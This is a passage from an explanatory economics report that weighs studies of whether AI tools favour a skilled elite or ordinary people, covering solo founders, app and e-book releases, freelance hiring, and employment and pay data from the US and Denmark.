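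Junior economists used AI more than senior ones and were more likely to use agents. Jiang and Wang therefore attribute the wider gap between the two groups to differences in how much people gain from AI, not in who uses it. Daniotti and colleagues' results suggest the same for programmers. In Jiang and Wang's model, AI does execution tasks that used to require an assistant, such as cleaning data and writing code. Senior economists then benefit less from having money for assistants, but their accumulated expertise becomes more valuable.

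However, research assistants have not obviously become redundant. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) covers 56,585 economics working papers. On average, economists credit 0.55 more assistants on papers that include a statement about AI use than on their own papers that don't. The average paper without such a statement credits 0.83 assistants. Large projects may need more help from both AI and assistants, so this doesn't show that using AI leads economists to hire more assistants.

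Evidence from neighbouring fields contradicts the pattern by seniority. Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025) compared social and behavioural scientists who began using AI with similar ones who did not. The users published more papers, in somewhat better journals, and early-career researchers gained most. Economics papers take years to write and publish, so Jiang and Wang's results for junior economists may change as those economists' recent projects are published. For now, seniority seems to help in some settings and not in others, and neither study found a small group of users far ahead of everyone else.

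### Who uses AI, and who gets the best models

Even if skill made little difference, only people who use AI would benefit from it directly. The economist Alex Imas points out in *Who Uses AI (and How)?* that researchers running controlled studies tell everyone to use AI and usually train them, but most workplaces do neither.

AI use rises with income and with rank at work. Bailey cites Census figures that show the link with income. Imas notes in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that, in Anthropic's usage data, use of its AI is concentrated among white-collar workers with middle to upper wages and in tasks that require more education. He also cites a Boston Consulting Group survey in which managers used AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line staff.

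Anthropic's data describe its own customers, who may differ from the much larger group who use ChatGPT. The economist David Deming warned in a Hoover Institution interview that many surveys of AI use rely on convenience samples, made up of whoever is easy to reach. People who answer online surveys are probably more likely than others to use AI. Frequency of use is a poor guide to benefit, since the beginners in Daniotti and colleagues' data used AI most and gained least.

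People who do use AI may have different versions of it, as Axios's ladder from free users to insiders illustrates, and the version can matter more than the user's skill. The newer Claude model's 1.8-fold advantage in METR's pilot is far bigger than the difference Daniotti and colleagues found between senior and junior developers. The two studies measured different things, but the comparison suggests that some of what looks like skill may come from a better subscription. In Jahani and colleagues' experiment, adding detail to prompts did not make DALL-E 2 perform as well as DALL-E 3.

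Location can also restrict access. Daniotti and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic block users in China and Russia, where programmers used AI less at the end of 2024, although many people bypass the block.

An advantage from access alone tends to be temporary. Companies release their restricted models more widely or replace them, and developers such as Alibaba publish models that anyone can download and run. A subscription is worth less the sooner a free model catches up with the best paid one. Free models can also be useful without being the best. The Texas students who gained from ChatGPT had only the free version, and those who used it well gained far more than the others. But temporary access could still produce a lasting lead in a market where arriving early matters, because a few months can be enough to win customers who then stay.

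### Whether the skill will keep its value

Prompting skill may lose value because software can supply much of it. *Automatic Prompt Generation via Adaptive Selection of Prompting Techniques* (2025) describes a system that writes a prompt from only a plain description of a task. It matches the task to a group of similar ones and looks up which prompting techniques work for that group. Such a system can't account for preferences the user hasn't expressed. Jahani and colleagues' results suggest that it will help when the goals it was designed for match the user's and may do harm when they don't.

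Users may not need to write prompts if a company builds AI into software they already use. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied ready-to-use AI in online sellers' software. The AI raised sales, and the smallest firms gained most in proportion to their size. In the Kenyan experiment, by contrast, owners had to ask for advice and decide what to do with it, and only the stronger businesses gained.

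Expertise with a particular model also goes out of date. Jahani and colleagues note that prompts that work well with one version can fail with the next. Someone who spent 2023 collecting clever prompts may find few of them useful now, though being able to describe a goal clearly probably still helps.

Agents could make skill at using language models more valuable. A person who directs several agents writes fewer instructions for each step, but has to decide which jobs are worth doing, divide them up and check the results. Suppose an expert needs half an hour to check a finished job and a beginner needs two hours. In an eight-hour day, the expert can supervise 16 jobs and the beginner four. When each did one job a day by hand, the difference in checking speed hardly mattered. With agents, it leads to a fourfold gap in output, unless AI also becomes good enough to do the checking.

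Checking AI output depends mainly on knowledge of the work, and the evidence so far suggests that this knowledge matters more than familiarity with AI. Junior economists used agents more than their seniors did, yet the gap between them grew. In Jiang and Wang's model, gaps between researchers can also narrow at first and then widen if AI gets better at conceptual work. If these patterns hold, a school-leaver would do better to spend hundreds of hours learning a field well enough to recognise a bad answer than practising prompts.

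## Solo businesses, apps, books and freelance hiring: who succeeds

Almost anyone can set up a one-person company, put an app in Apple's store, publish a novel on Amazon or bid for freelance work. If language models give ordinary people a better chance, the effect should appear early in these markets. The companies that run the markets keep sales and hiring records, and researchers have used some of them to study who is entering, who earns the money and whether more able people still do better.

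### Founders who work alone

Stripe, a payments company, runs Atlas, a service for setting up startups. Carey (2026), in *Solo founding is at an all-time high*, reports that solo founders formed a record 63% of the corporations set up through Atlas in the second quarter of 2026. The median solo founder's revenue in the first six months of business fell 23% in 2025, while revenue at the top decile rose 19%. Solo founders in the top decile made 61 times as much as the median founder in 2025, up from about 34 times four years ago.

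Most of that widening seems to have happened in a single year. A 19% rise at the top and a 23% fall in the middle multiply the ratio by 1.19/0.77, or about 1.55, so the ratio must have been close to 40 in 2024.

The median can fall even if nobody earns less. Suppose five founders earn $100, $500, $1,000, $5,000 and $40,000, so the median is $1,000. If all five earn the same the next year, but two hobbyists join them and earn nothing, the median falls to $500. *Atlas Year* (Collison, 2025) reports that Atlas incorporations rose 36% in 2025. When revenues are this unequal, even a small influx of newcomers can lower the median. If revenues follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve that often fits incomes, 7% more startups with almost no revenue would lower the median by 23%.

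But a rush of small entrants would also lower the revenue needed to get into the top tenth, because the top tenth of a longer list reaches further down it. In the same calculation, that threshold falls by 11%, whereas Stripe measured a rise of 19%. The leading solo founders of 2025 therefore did earn more than those of 2024. Some of them may be people who would once have looked for a technical co-founder but can now start alone, which moves strong companies into the solo figures.

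Carey also examined thousands of solo startups from 2022 and 2023 that had at least two years of revenue. Startups whose product depends on an AI model earned almost twice as much over that time as the others. They were ahead from about the 50th percentile to the 95th, but at the 99th percentile the two groups earned nearly the same. If AI were creating a tiny elite, the gap should be largest at the very top. However, the comparison groups startups by product, so it doesn't measure how well founders use AI. A founder who wrote an ordinary accounting program with Claude's help would be in the non-AI group. The difference in revenue may also reflect customers' enthusiasm for AI products in those years.

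At top-decile startups, nearly 30% of first-month customers came back the next month, compared with 8% at startups in the middle. This is some evidence that the best sellers were better products, because luck is less likely to bring customers back than to bring them in once. Part of the difference comes from subscriptions renewing automatically, since founders in the top decile were also 20 to 26 percentage points more likely to charge by subscription.

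Stripe sells Atlas to the kind of people Carey describes, and the article ends with an advertisement for it. A falling median is unlikely to help sell Atlas, so that figure is easier to believe than the advice on how to join the top decile.

Total US applications to start a business have also surged since late 2024, while applications from businesses that the Census Bureau considers likely to hire staff have stayed fairly flat, according to *The age of the solopreneur* (2026), by Stripe's own economists Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank. They argue that fraud does not explain the surge. In 2020 a federal loan programme gave people a reason to register businesses that barely existed, but no comparable subsidy exists now. Registrations have also risen in Australia, Finland and France. The share of businesses that reached $1 million in total revenue within a year of joining Stripe was about 30%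 higher for those that joined in 2025 than for those that joined in 2023, whereas an influx of empty shell companies would have lowered it.

The $1 million figure is a good answer to the worry about fraud, but it is weaker evidence about solo founders, because it includes businesses with employees and an established firm that switches to Stripe could pass $1 million within weeks. It is also compatible with a falling median. The number of solo businesses earning over $100,000 a year has grown by a third since 2022, according to Carey, while the number earning over $1 million more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, according to The Peak. The superstar theory would predict faster growth at the higher threshold. Census counts of high-earning solo businesses need more care, because in 2022 the Census Bureau raised the revenue above which it assumes a business must have employees, and many firms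 were reclassified as solo.

It is hard to tell how much of the surge is due to AI. Marginal Revolution's *New Business Formation is Surging–Again* (2026) counts a record 2.9 million new US businesses from January to May 2026 and credits a mix of payment services, cloud software and now AI, which together let one person do the work of a small staff. But business formation first jumped in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and has not returned to its earlier trend. Analysts at the financial firm Citadel, cited in PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs*, found that the median startup at the earliest funding stage went from five employees to four in early 2023, one quarter after ChatGPT's release, but they note that interest rates were also rising at the time.

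Most solo businesses are small. The 29.8 million US firms without employees have a combined revenue of about $1.7 trillion, an average of $57,000 each before costs, according to Census figures in a Fortune (2026) article on solo founders. Investors still prefer teams. Solo founders started 30% of new companies in 2024 but raised only 14.7% of the cash in that year's priced funding rounds, according to Carta's *Solo Founders Report 2025* (2025). Among Atlas startups, top-decile companies with several founders earned 53% more after two years than top-decile solo companies.

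*Main Street Entrepreneurship, Powered by ChatGPT* (Wadman, 2026), an OpenAI study, reports that at least 4 million Americans used ChatGPT in March 2026 to plan, start, run or grow a business. The study used software to classify that month's messages from more than 300,000 randomly chosen US users, and counted only people who clearly tied a business to themselves. These business users were mostly in trades such as consulting, online retail and home repairs, and their most common use was writing marketing copy.

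About 71% of them already had a business. The share was 67% among those on the free plan and 81% among those on Pro, the most expensive consumer plan, according to OpenAI's *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026). OpenAI thinks this means demand deepens once a business has real customers. It could equally mean that people with business income can afford a better plan. OpenAI expects more modest businesses that start faster or survive longer, not necessarily a wave of high-growth startups.

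Neither OpenAI document includes data on what these people earn. A different OpenAI study, covered by Fortune (2026) in August, found no meaningful link between a company's revenue per employee and how much its staff used ChatGPT. But the revenue figures dated from before the staff had ChatGPT, so they can't show whether it helped. The Kenyan trial measured revenue after owners got AI advice and found no gain on average.

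### The missing apps

In *Where's the Shovelware?* (September 2025), the programmer Mike Judge asked why, if AI coding tools were so good, nobody could see the results. He had been an early enthusiast who thought AI made him about 25% faster. After reading about METR's first trial, he timed his own work, but his data were too noisy to prove anything without another four months of records.

His main argument, which didn't depend on that test, was that if millions of developers had become extraordinarily productive, there should be a flood of "shovelware", low-quality software produced in bulk. He expected to see "10,000 Tetris clones on Steam", the online games shop, but he had data suggesting that no such flood had come. In *Why aren't you using AI to get rich?*, marco agreed and added that faster coding might not produce more software, because in many companies coding isn't the slow part.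 One commenter had spent four hours in meetings only to learn that the job was different from what the manager had asked for.

*I've got your shovelware right here* (Searls, 2025) objected that much of Judge's data stopped around March or April 2025, just when the tools became useful. Later counts support this objection. Sensor Tower figures reported in *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley, 2026) show that the number of new apps in Apple's App Store fell 48% between 2016 and 2024, then rose 30% in 2025, to nearly 600,000. In the first quarter of 2026 it was 235,800, up 84% on a year earlier. These figures imply about 128,000 new apps in the first quarter of 2025 and an average of about 155,000 in each of the next three, so the rise had barely begun when much of Judge's data ended.

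A second research firm, Appfigures, reports similar growth. Its article *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year in Nearly a Decade* (2025) counted 557,000 new apps in 2025, up 24%. Tech Edition's *App store growth surges as AI tools fuel new wave* (2026) cites Appfigures data for early 2026 that show releases up 60% across the Apple and Google stores and up 80% on Apple's alone. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026) urges strong caution about such firms' numbers, but finds the boom believable because it began around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, a model unusually good at coding.

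The surge in new apps is less impressive by historical standards. At its first-quarter pace, the App Store would get about 940,000 new apps in 2026. Appfigures puts the 2016 figure at 1 million, before developers had AI coding assistants. AI seems to have reversed a long decline and brought releases back towards their old peak.

Store counts also miss software that people write for themselves. Walker (2026), in *The shovelware cometh*, comments on a sharp rise in "Show HN" posts, in which programmers present their projects on the forum Hacker News. Walker suspects that many more people build something with AI but never show it to anyone because they couldn't answer questions about it.

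So more people are making apps than in 2024, and Judge's puzzle has mostly been resolved. But we can't tell from release counts whether anyone downloads these apps or whether the makers of the popular ones have changed. The evidence on books is better, because researchers have matched what people publish with what readers buy.

### Books and songs that nobody asked for

The largest study, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), covers about ten million e-books released on Amazon between 2020 and 2025. Using Amazon's search results, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that releases held steady at about 100,000 a month until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. They then ran the first 1,000 words of about 48,000 randomly chosen books through an AI detector. It found AI text in almost none of the books from before 2023, 30% of those from 2023, 45%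 of those from 2024 and more than 60% by late 2025.

Amazon disputes the tripling but won't share its own figures, according to FlowingData (2026). The detector offers a check that doesn't depend on Amazon, and the AI share of releases it found is close to what the share would be if AI accounted for all the growth since 2022.

Reimers and Waldfogel had no sales data for most books, so they used the number of reader ratings, which tracks sales closely. Books with AI text got about 61% fewer ratings than comparable books without it. They also ranked the new books in each category and month by popularity. Where releases grew fastest, the top 200 books were no more popular than before but the books below them were, so AI added many moderately successful books and hardly changed the top of the list. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised the benefit to readers, beyond what they paid,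 by about 7% in 2025, when releases had tripled.

They also followed individual authors in eight narrow categories, such as women sleuths and alternative history. Authors whose earlier books had sold poorly were the most likely to start using AI. More than 40% of recent books by newcomers contained AI text, compared with about 10% of those by authors who had published before 2023. Most of the gap in popularity between books with and without AI text therefore comes from which authors use AI. When the same author wrote some books with AI and some without, the AI books did worse, which accounts for a bit more than a third of the gap. This same-author difference shrank each year, apparently because the models improved, since authors who had published more AI books did not do measurably better.

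Established authors have released more books since 2024 than before. In *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), a newer version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel add that established authors' output of books without AI text stayed stable.

Even so, human writers may be earning less for each book. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* examined 14,419 self-published novels with actual sales figures, in genres such as romance, fantasy and crime. The number of books with sales in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew ninefold. But the sample contains only books released since January 2023, so the catalogue would have grown 13-fold by early 2026 even if authors had released the same number every quarter. Comparing each book's revenue in its first 90 days avoids this problem. Between 2023 and 2025 that revenue fell in six of the eight genres studied,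 and for books without AI text it fell in seven. The exception was fantasy and horror, which AI reached latest and least, and where books without AI text earned 35% more.

Some people did make money with AI. The best-selling novel with substantial AI text (more than a quarter of the book) sold 80,431 copies and brought in $643,000 before Amazon's cut. The top-earning author name brought in $1.7 million before Amazon's cut from eight such titles. One romance author reportedly published more than 200 novels in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, or about 250 each. These cases suggest that publishing many books is a poor substitute for publishing one that readers want, but they are too few to show how often either strategy works.

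Music is the more extreme case. The streaming service Deezer said in October 2026 that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day (*AI music toggle lets users filter content*).

| | Share of what people publish | Share of what people buy or play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-published genre novels with substantial AI text, 2023 to early 2026 | 20% | 12% of sales, 10% of the best-selling twentieth |
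| Fully AI-generated music on Deezer, 2026 | More than half of uploads on peak days | 1% to 3% of plays |

In 2025, Deezer found that up to 85% of plays of AI tracks were fraudulent, typically generated to collect royalties without an audience. If that rate still held, genuine plays of AI music could be as low as 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays.

The two rows aren't directly comparable. New songs compete with decades of old ones, so new human recordings also get a smaller share of plays than of uploads. Deezer also labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, while Amazon asks authors to disclose AI-generated text but doesn't tell buyers. AI novels may do better than AI songs partly because readers can't tell they are AI-generated. The success of newcomers who use AI therefore depends on how platforms treat AI work as well as on the work itself.

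Books and music both have many new entrants, but there is little sign so far that they reach the top. By the first quarters of 2026, though, books with substantial AI text held about 20% of sales in the novels sample, up from almost nothing three years earlier, so the averages in the table are somewhat out of date.

### Freelancers who all look good on paper

People buying apps and books choose among finished products, but a client hiring a freelancer has to choose before the work exists. On Freelancer.com, about 60 applications can arrive within minutes of a job being posted, according to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the most able fifth of workers got 19% fewer jobs and the least able fifth got 14% more. This is an extreme case, because the simulation assumes that employers learn nothing from written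 proposals.

Galdin and Silbert compared jobs posted before ChatGPT's release with jobs posted after March 2024. For each period, they calculated the price cut that would help a worker as much as a one-standard-deviation improvement in their proposal or in their reputation score.

| One standard deviation better on | Worth in price, before language models | Worth in price, after March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
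| Tailoring of the proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Reputation score on the platform | $27.96 | $46.24 |

Employers gave tailored proposals 42% less weight than before and reputation 65% more. They had good reason to, because proposals no longer predicted how a job would turn out, while reputation was still a good predictor of a five-star rating.

In Galdin and Silbert's data, the time a worker spent reading the job description and writing the proposal predicted a five-star finish almost as well after language models arrived as before. But employers could no longer see that effort. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less time. Skill and care were still linked to good work, but employers were less able to find them in advance.

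The 19% and 14% figures also depend on how the model defines ability. Galdin and Silbert could not observe ability directly, so they inferred it from the prices workers asked and the effort they put into proposals. In their estimates, the worker characteristics an employer can see, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the differences in ability, which is why losing proposals as a signal of ability does so much damage. If reputation is a better guide than that, as its link with five-star ratings suggests, the real shift towards weaker workers would be smaller.

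Hiring did shift on Upwork, another freelance platform. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, measured how well workers' profiles and hourly rates predicted demand from clients before and after ChatGPT, and compared types of work that AI can do much of with types it can't. The data cover 2.26 million contracts and 49,610 freelancers, according to UX Tigers. In the work more exposed to AI, profiles came to matter less and price more. The hiring advantage of freelancers with stronger credentials and reputations narrowed by 6.2% after ChatGPT and by 10.3% by early 2026, and cheaper workers in the most exposed jobs won 7.9% more contracts, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

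More than three years after ChatGPT's release, stronger freelancers still had about nine-tenths of their earlier advantage. The link between skill and success had weakened, but success was still far from random.

There are two possible explanations. Clients may be unable to tell good freelancers from bad ones, as on Freelancer.com. Or there may be compression, with AI improving weaker freelancers' work so much that a strong one is no longer worth the extra money. Siddiq and Zhang's word "commoditization" suggests the second. What happens after hiring could distinguish the two. If clients can't judge quality, cheaper freelancers should disappoint them more often than expensive ones used to, whereas complaints shouldn't rise if AI has narrowed the gap in quality. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that they can't see why any particular client chose one freelancer over another.

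Upwork (2026) argues instead that the value of AI is concentrated in complex work where people add expertise and judgment. Upwork has an interest in that conclusion because it earns its money from skilled freelancing. But the two accounts could both be true if freelancers now compete mainly on price for routine jobs exposed to AI, but not for harder ones.

The loss of information may also be temporary. Galdin suggests that employers could interview applicants live, set tests, or hire someone for the first 10% of a job as a trial. Platforms could use AI to pick out workers who have completed similar jobs. All of these would restore some of the link between skill and success, but selecting on past jobs would also favour workers with a record on the platform over talented beginners.

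### Whether the same people keep winning

More entry is easy to document in all these markets, and growing concentration is fairly clear among solo founders. Telling whether the winners are skilled or lucky requires knowing whether the same people keep succeeding, which hardly anyone has measured.

Carey quotes Marc Lou, who has started 34 companies alone, and Pauline Clavelloux, who has started four. The records of such founders could show whether people who reach the top decile once usually do so again with their next company. But Stripe's published comparisons treat each startup separately, so they don't show which startups have the same founder.

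The US government could do this for the whole country. *Business Owners and the Self-Employed* (2025) describes a Census dataset that tracks the owners of tens of millions of businesses without employees over time, including when they start or close a business and when they move to or from a salaried job. Researchers could use it to see who stays in the top decile before and after language models arrived.

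The closest measure of persistence comes from the study of self-published novels, which tracked the 25 best-selling sampled books in each genre from quarter to quarter. The proportion of books without AI text that kept their place fell to about 28% at its lowest, then recovered unevenly to about 62%. The share of newcomers to the list that had substantial AI text rose from almost none to 31%. The fall and recovery may not mean that success became more random and then less so, because the sample started with no books in 2023 and a list changes faster while it is still filling up. There is also no figure from before language models for comparison, and a novel can drop off the list because its author has replaced it with a new bestseller.

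Reimers and Waldfogel have better data for this. They cover every e-book released since 2008 in eight categories, with its author and number of ratings. Someone could check whether an author's last book has become a worse predictor of the next one's success since 2022, much as Ibrahim and Zaki did for programmers, and could include authors who started after ChatGPT. This would be harder for people who publish in bulk, because they often use several names. The romance author with 200 novels reportedly used 21 names, and would appear in the data as 21 separate beginners.

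## Employment and pay in occupations exposed to AI

Most people work for an employer, so the effect of language models on their income depends on whom employers hire and how much they pay. Payroll and tax records cover millions of employees and follow them over time, but they rarely show who uses a language model. Most researchers therefore compare occupations in which AI could do a lot of the work with occupations in which it could do little.

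### How researchers measure exposure

An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that a language model could do or speed up. The most widely used scores come from Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues, who had people and GPT-4 rate the tasks listed in O*NET, a US government database of occupations. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality, a half if that would require extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, of which four score 1, four score a half and two score 0, its exposure is 0.6.

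*AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) lists mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders among the most exposed occupations, and cleaners and manual labourers among the least.

Eloundou's scores estimate what AI could do, while Anthropic's Economic Index counts what people ask Claude to do. The index separates requests in which Claude does the task from those in which it helps a person do it. It is closer to real use, but it covers only one company's customers.

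*Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence* (Monroe, 2025) finds that exposure is higher among better-paid workers, though this depends on how people use AI. Comparing exposed with unexposed occupations therefore partly means comparing office work with kitchen and construction work, and office work changed in many ways after 2020. To allow for this, researchers compare changes instead of levels. Suppose employment grew 10% in unexposed occupations after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 4% in exposed ones. The six-point difference could be due to AI if the two groups had been growing at the same pace before, but it may have another cause if exposed occupations were already falling behind.

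### Why compression can show up as lost jobs

In the customer support trial, AI raised novices' productivity most, but that doesn't mean their pay or job prospects improved. Suppose a support centre handles 10,000 problems a week with 100 novices, who solve 40 each, and 100 experts, who solve 60 each. A language model raises each novice's output by 30%, to 52, and leaves each expert's at 60.

The centre can now solve 11,200 problems. If customers bring that many, it can keep all its staff and may pay novices more. If they still bring 10,000, it can manage with 23 fewer novices or 20 fewer experts. It could also hold down experts' pay, since an expert now solves only 15% more problems than a novice, down from 50%.

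| What the employer does | Novices' pay | Experts' pay | Jobs for novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the gain with novices | Rises | Unchanged | Unchanged or more |
| Uses novices in place of experts | Unchanged or rises | Falls | More |
| Does the same work with fewer novices | Unchanged | Unchanged | Fewer |

Here AI narrowed the gap between what experts and novices produce, but an economist who saw only the payroll in the last row might conclude that it helps experts and not novices.

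### Young workers on American payrolls

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for more than 26 million American workers. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They divide the workers into six age groups, from 22–25 to 50 and over.

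Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore find no sign of widespread job losses from AI.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The same shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

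The shortfall comes from reduced hiring. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen at least as much in exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. The shortfall therefore mainly affects people looking for a first job. Unemployment among recent graduates rose 1.6 percentage points in three years to 5.6% in early 2026, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR).

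Employment changes also varied with how people used AI. In occupations where people mostly have Claude do the task, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10% for each standard deviation of such use. Where Claude mostly helps people, employment of the youngest workers did not fall measurably, and employment of workers aged 41 to 49 rose by about 2% per standard deviation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people learn from books and courses and complements knowledge they pick up on the job, which fits the finding that senior programmers gained most on GitHub.

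Base salaries hardly diverged by age or exposure. The combination of fewer novices and unchanged pay matches the last row of the table. However, base salary leaves out bonuses and company shares, which are largest in the best-paid exposed occupations. If AI has enriched a skilled elite of employees, much of the money could be in those bonuses and shares.

### Interest rates, overhiring and remote work

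Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study in which job advertisements fell more in occupations exposed to AI. The fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November. This timing fits the rise in interest rates, which began in March 2022, better than it fits AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation and others by adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to them. The table shows the difference in employment growth, in percentage points, between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from November 2022 to June 2026. A negative number means that employment growth was lower in the most exposed fifth. These results come from firms in the data since 2018, a slightly different sample from the one used for the 19% figure.

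| Age | No adjustment | Interest rates | Remote work | Share of graduates | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −17.8 | −15.2 | −9.1 | −8.0 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −6.2 | −6.6 | −4.5 | −4.4 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | −1.1 | +1.5 | +1.3 | +1.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −0.9 | −2.7 | −2.9 | −2.9 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. But the measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected office jobs.

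Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, which could have hurt young programmers even without AI. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations, the estimate for the youngest workers barely changed, and without technology firms it was only slightly smaller. Compared with 2018–2019, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic rise, a reversal roughly complete by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards.

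Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation, because novices may be more difficult to train from a distance and many exposed jobs can be done from home. Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that the link between exposure and junior hiring weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this method as closely as they could on the payroll records and still found the link. It also appears in exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

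Adjusting for education halves the estimate, and with all three adjustments the remaining −8.0 could be due to chance. Perhaps the pandemic damaged young graduates' education, or demand for graduates fell for some reason other than AI. But if AI replaces what people learn at university, adjusting for education removes part of its effect. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, none has more than 35% graduates, so few jobs in the data can help separate these explanations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat −18 and −9 as the ends of a range and don't claim that AI caused the decline.

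The payroll sample may also overstate the national decline, because ADP's clients tend to be large. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps were similar, at 23 and 21 points. The evidence for a decline is therefore strongest for young office workers and weak for young people in general.

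Some of the missing junior workers may be working at small firms outside the sample, or for themselves. A graduate who gives up on finding a junior job and starts a one-person company is absent from these data but may appear in Stripe's.

Studies using other American data also disagree. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites Johnston and Makridis, who found that employment rose in exposed sectors through 2024, and Tucker, who found less early-career hiring in exposed industries soon after ChatGPT's release. Some of the trends in Tucker's data may have begun before the release.

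### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

If AI is causing the fall in junior hiring, the fall should be largest where employers use AI. ADP removes firms' names from its payroll data, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could check this only roughly. They grouped states by how much their residents use Claude. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the highest use and fell least in the states with the lowest use.

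*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) identifies individual firms in online résumés and job advertisements covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. It counts a firm as an AI adopter if the firm had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They were under 4% of the firms in the data but had about 16% of the jobs.

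Junior employment followed the same trend at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. Six quarters after the start of 2023, it had fallen by about 9% at adopters relative to other firms, while senior employment continued on its earlier trend. The decline came from slower hiring, as in the payroll study. The result also held when Hosseini and Lichtinger compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm, which rules out causes that affect a whole company equally, such as poor sales.

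In job advertisements for juniors, firms that adopted AI became less likely to list tasks that AI can do. These firms did not give juniors tasks that seniors used to do, which is how novices would benefit from AI narrowing the skill gap. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, a tool that makes juniors more productive reduces the number of juniors a firm needs unless they take over some senior work.

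The decline was largest among graduates of mid-ranking universities and smaller among those from the most and least prestigious ones. If employers were keeping only an elite, graduates of the least prestigious universities should have had the largest decline. The pattern may have arisen because firms still want the strongest candidates for difficult work and the cheapest for the rest.

Junior employment began to fall surprisingly early, in the first months of 2023, when AI could do far less junior work than it can now. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. If firms overestimated how much AI could do, or how soon, the decline could prove temporary.

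### Danish records of pay and hours

Denmark has the best data on individual users. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses a survey in which about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces reported in late 2024 how they used chatbots. They worked in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accounting, teaching, journalism and software development. The paper links their answers to monthly government records of each person's earnings and hours.

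Chatbot users earned more than similar people who didn't use one, by about 9% if their employer encouraged chatbot use and 4% if not. They had earned the same premium before ChatGPT existed, so a survey of current pay alone would have wrongly suggested that it was a reward for skill with AI.

After ChatGPT's release, the earnings and hours of chatbot users and non-users moved together. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction after two years. They also found no effect among daily users or among people who said they saved more than an hour a day. In their survey, 97.7% of users said that chatbots had not changed their earnings.

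*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, found that users reported saving 2.8% of their working hours on average, and that between 3% and 7% of this gain reached their pay. Someone earning $60,000 a year would save time worth $1,680 and receive $50 to $118 of that in salary.

Some of the remaining time savings may not be real, since METR's programmers also overestimated how much AI helped them. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks at work. Chatbots also created new work. Teachers, for example, now have to detect homework that students wrote with AI. Employers may have received more or better work for the same wages, but Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't check this because the Danish data on company finances end in 2022.

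These results count against the skilled-elite scenario for employees, at least up to 2024, but they don't exclude a very small elite. If one user in a hundred had doubled their income and nobody else's had changed, average earnings would have risen by 1%, too little for the study to detect.

Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release, especially into IT support and office work, which don't require a licence or a particular degree. The few who switched had earnings growth 12 percentage points higher than other employed Danes. People often change occupation for better pay, so AI probably accounts for only part of this difference. Still, this is the closest the Danish data come to showing that language models help ordinary people get better jobs.

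Early-career employment also fell in several of the 11 occupations, but not because of the workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Early-career workers' share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from about 8%. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that chatbot adoption can explain at most 0.14 points of that decline.

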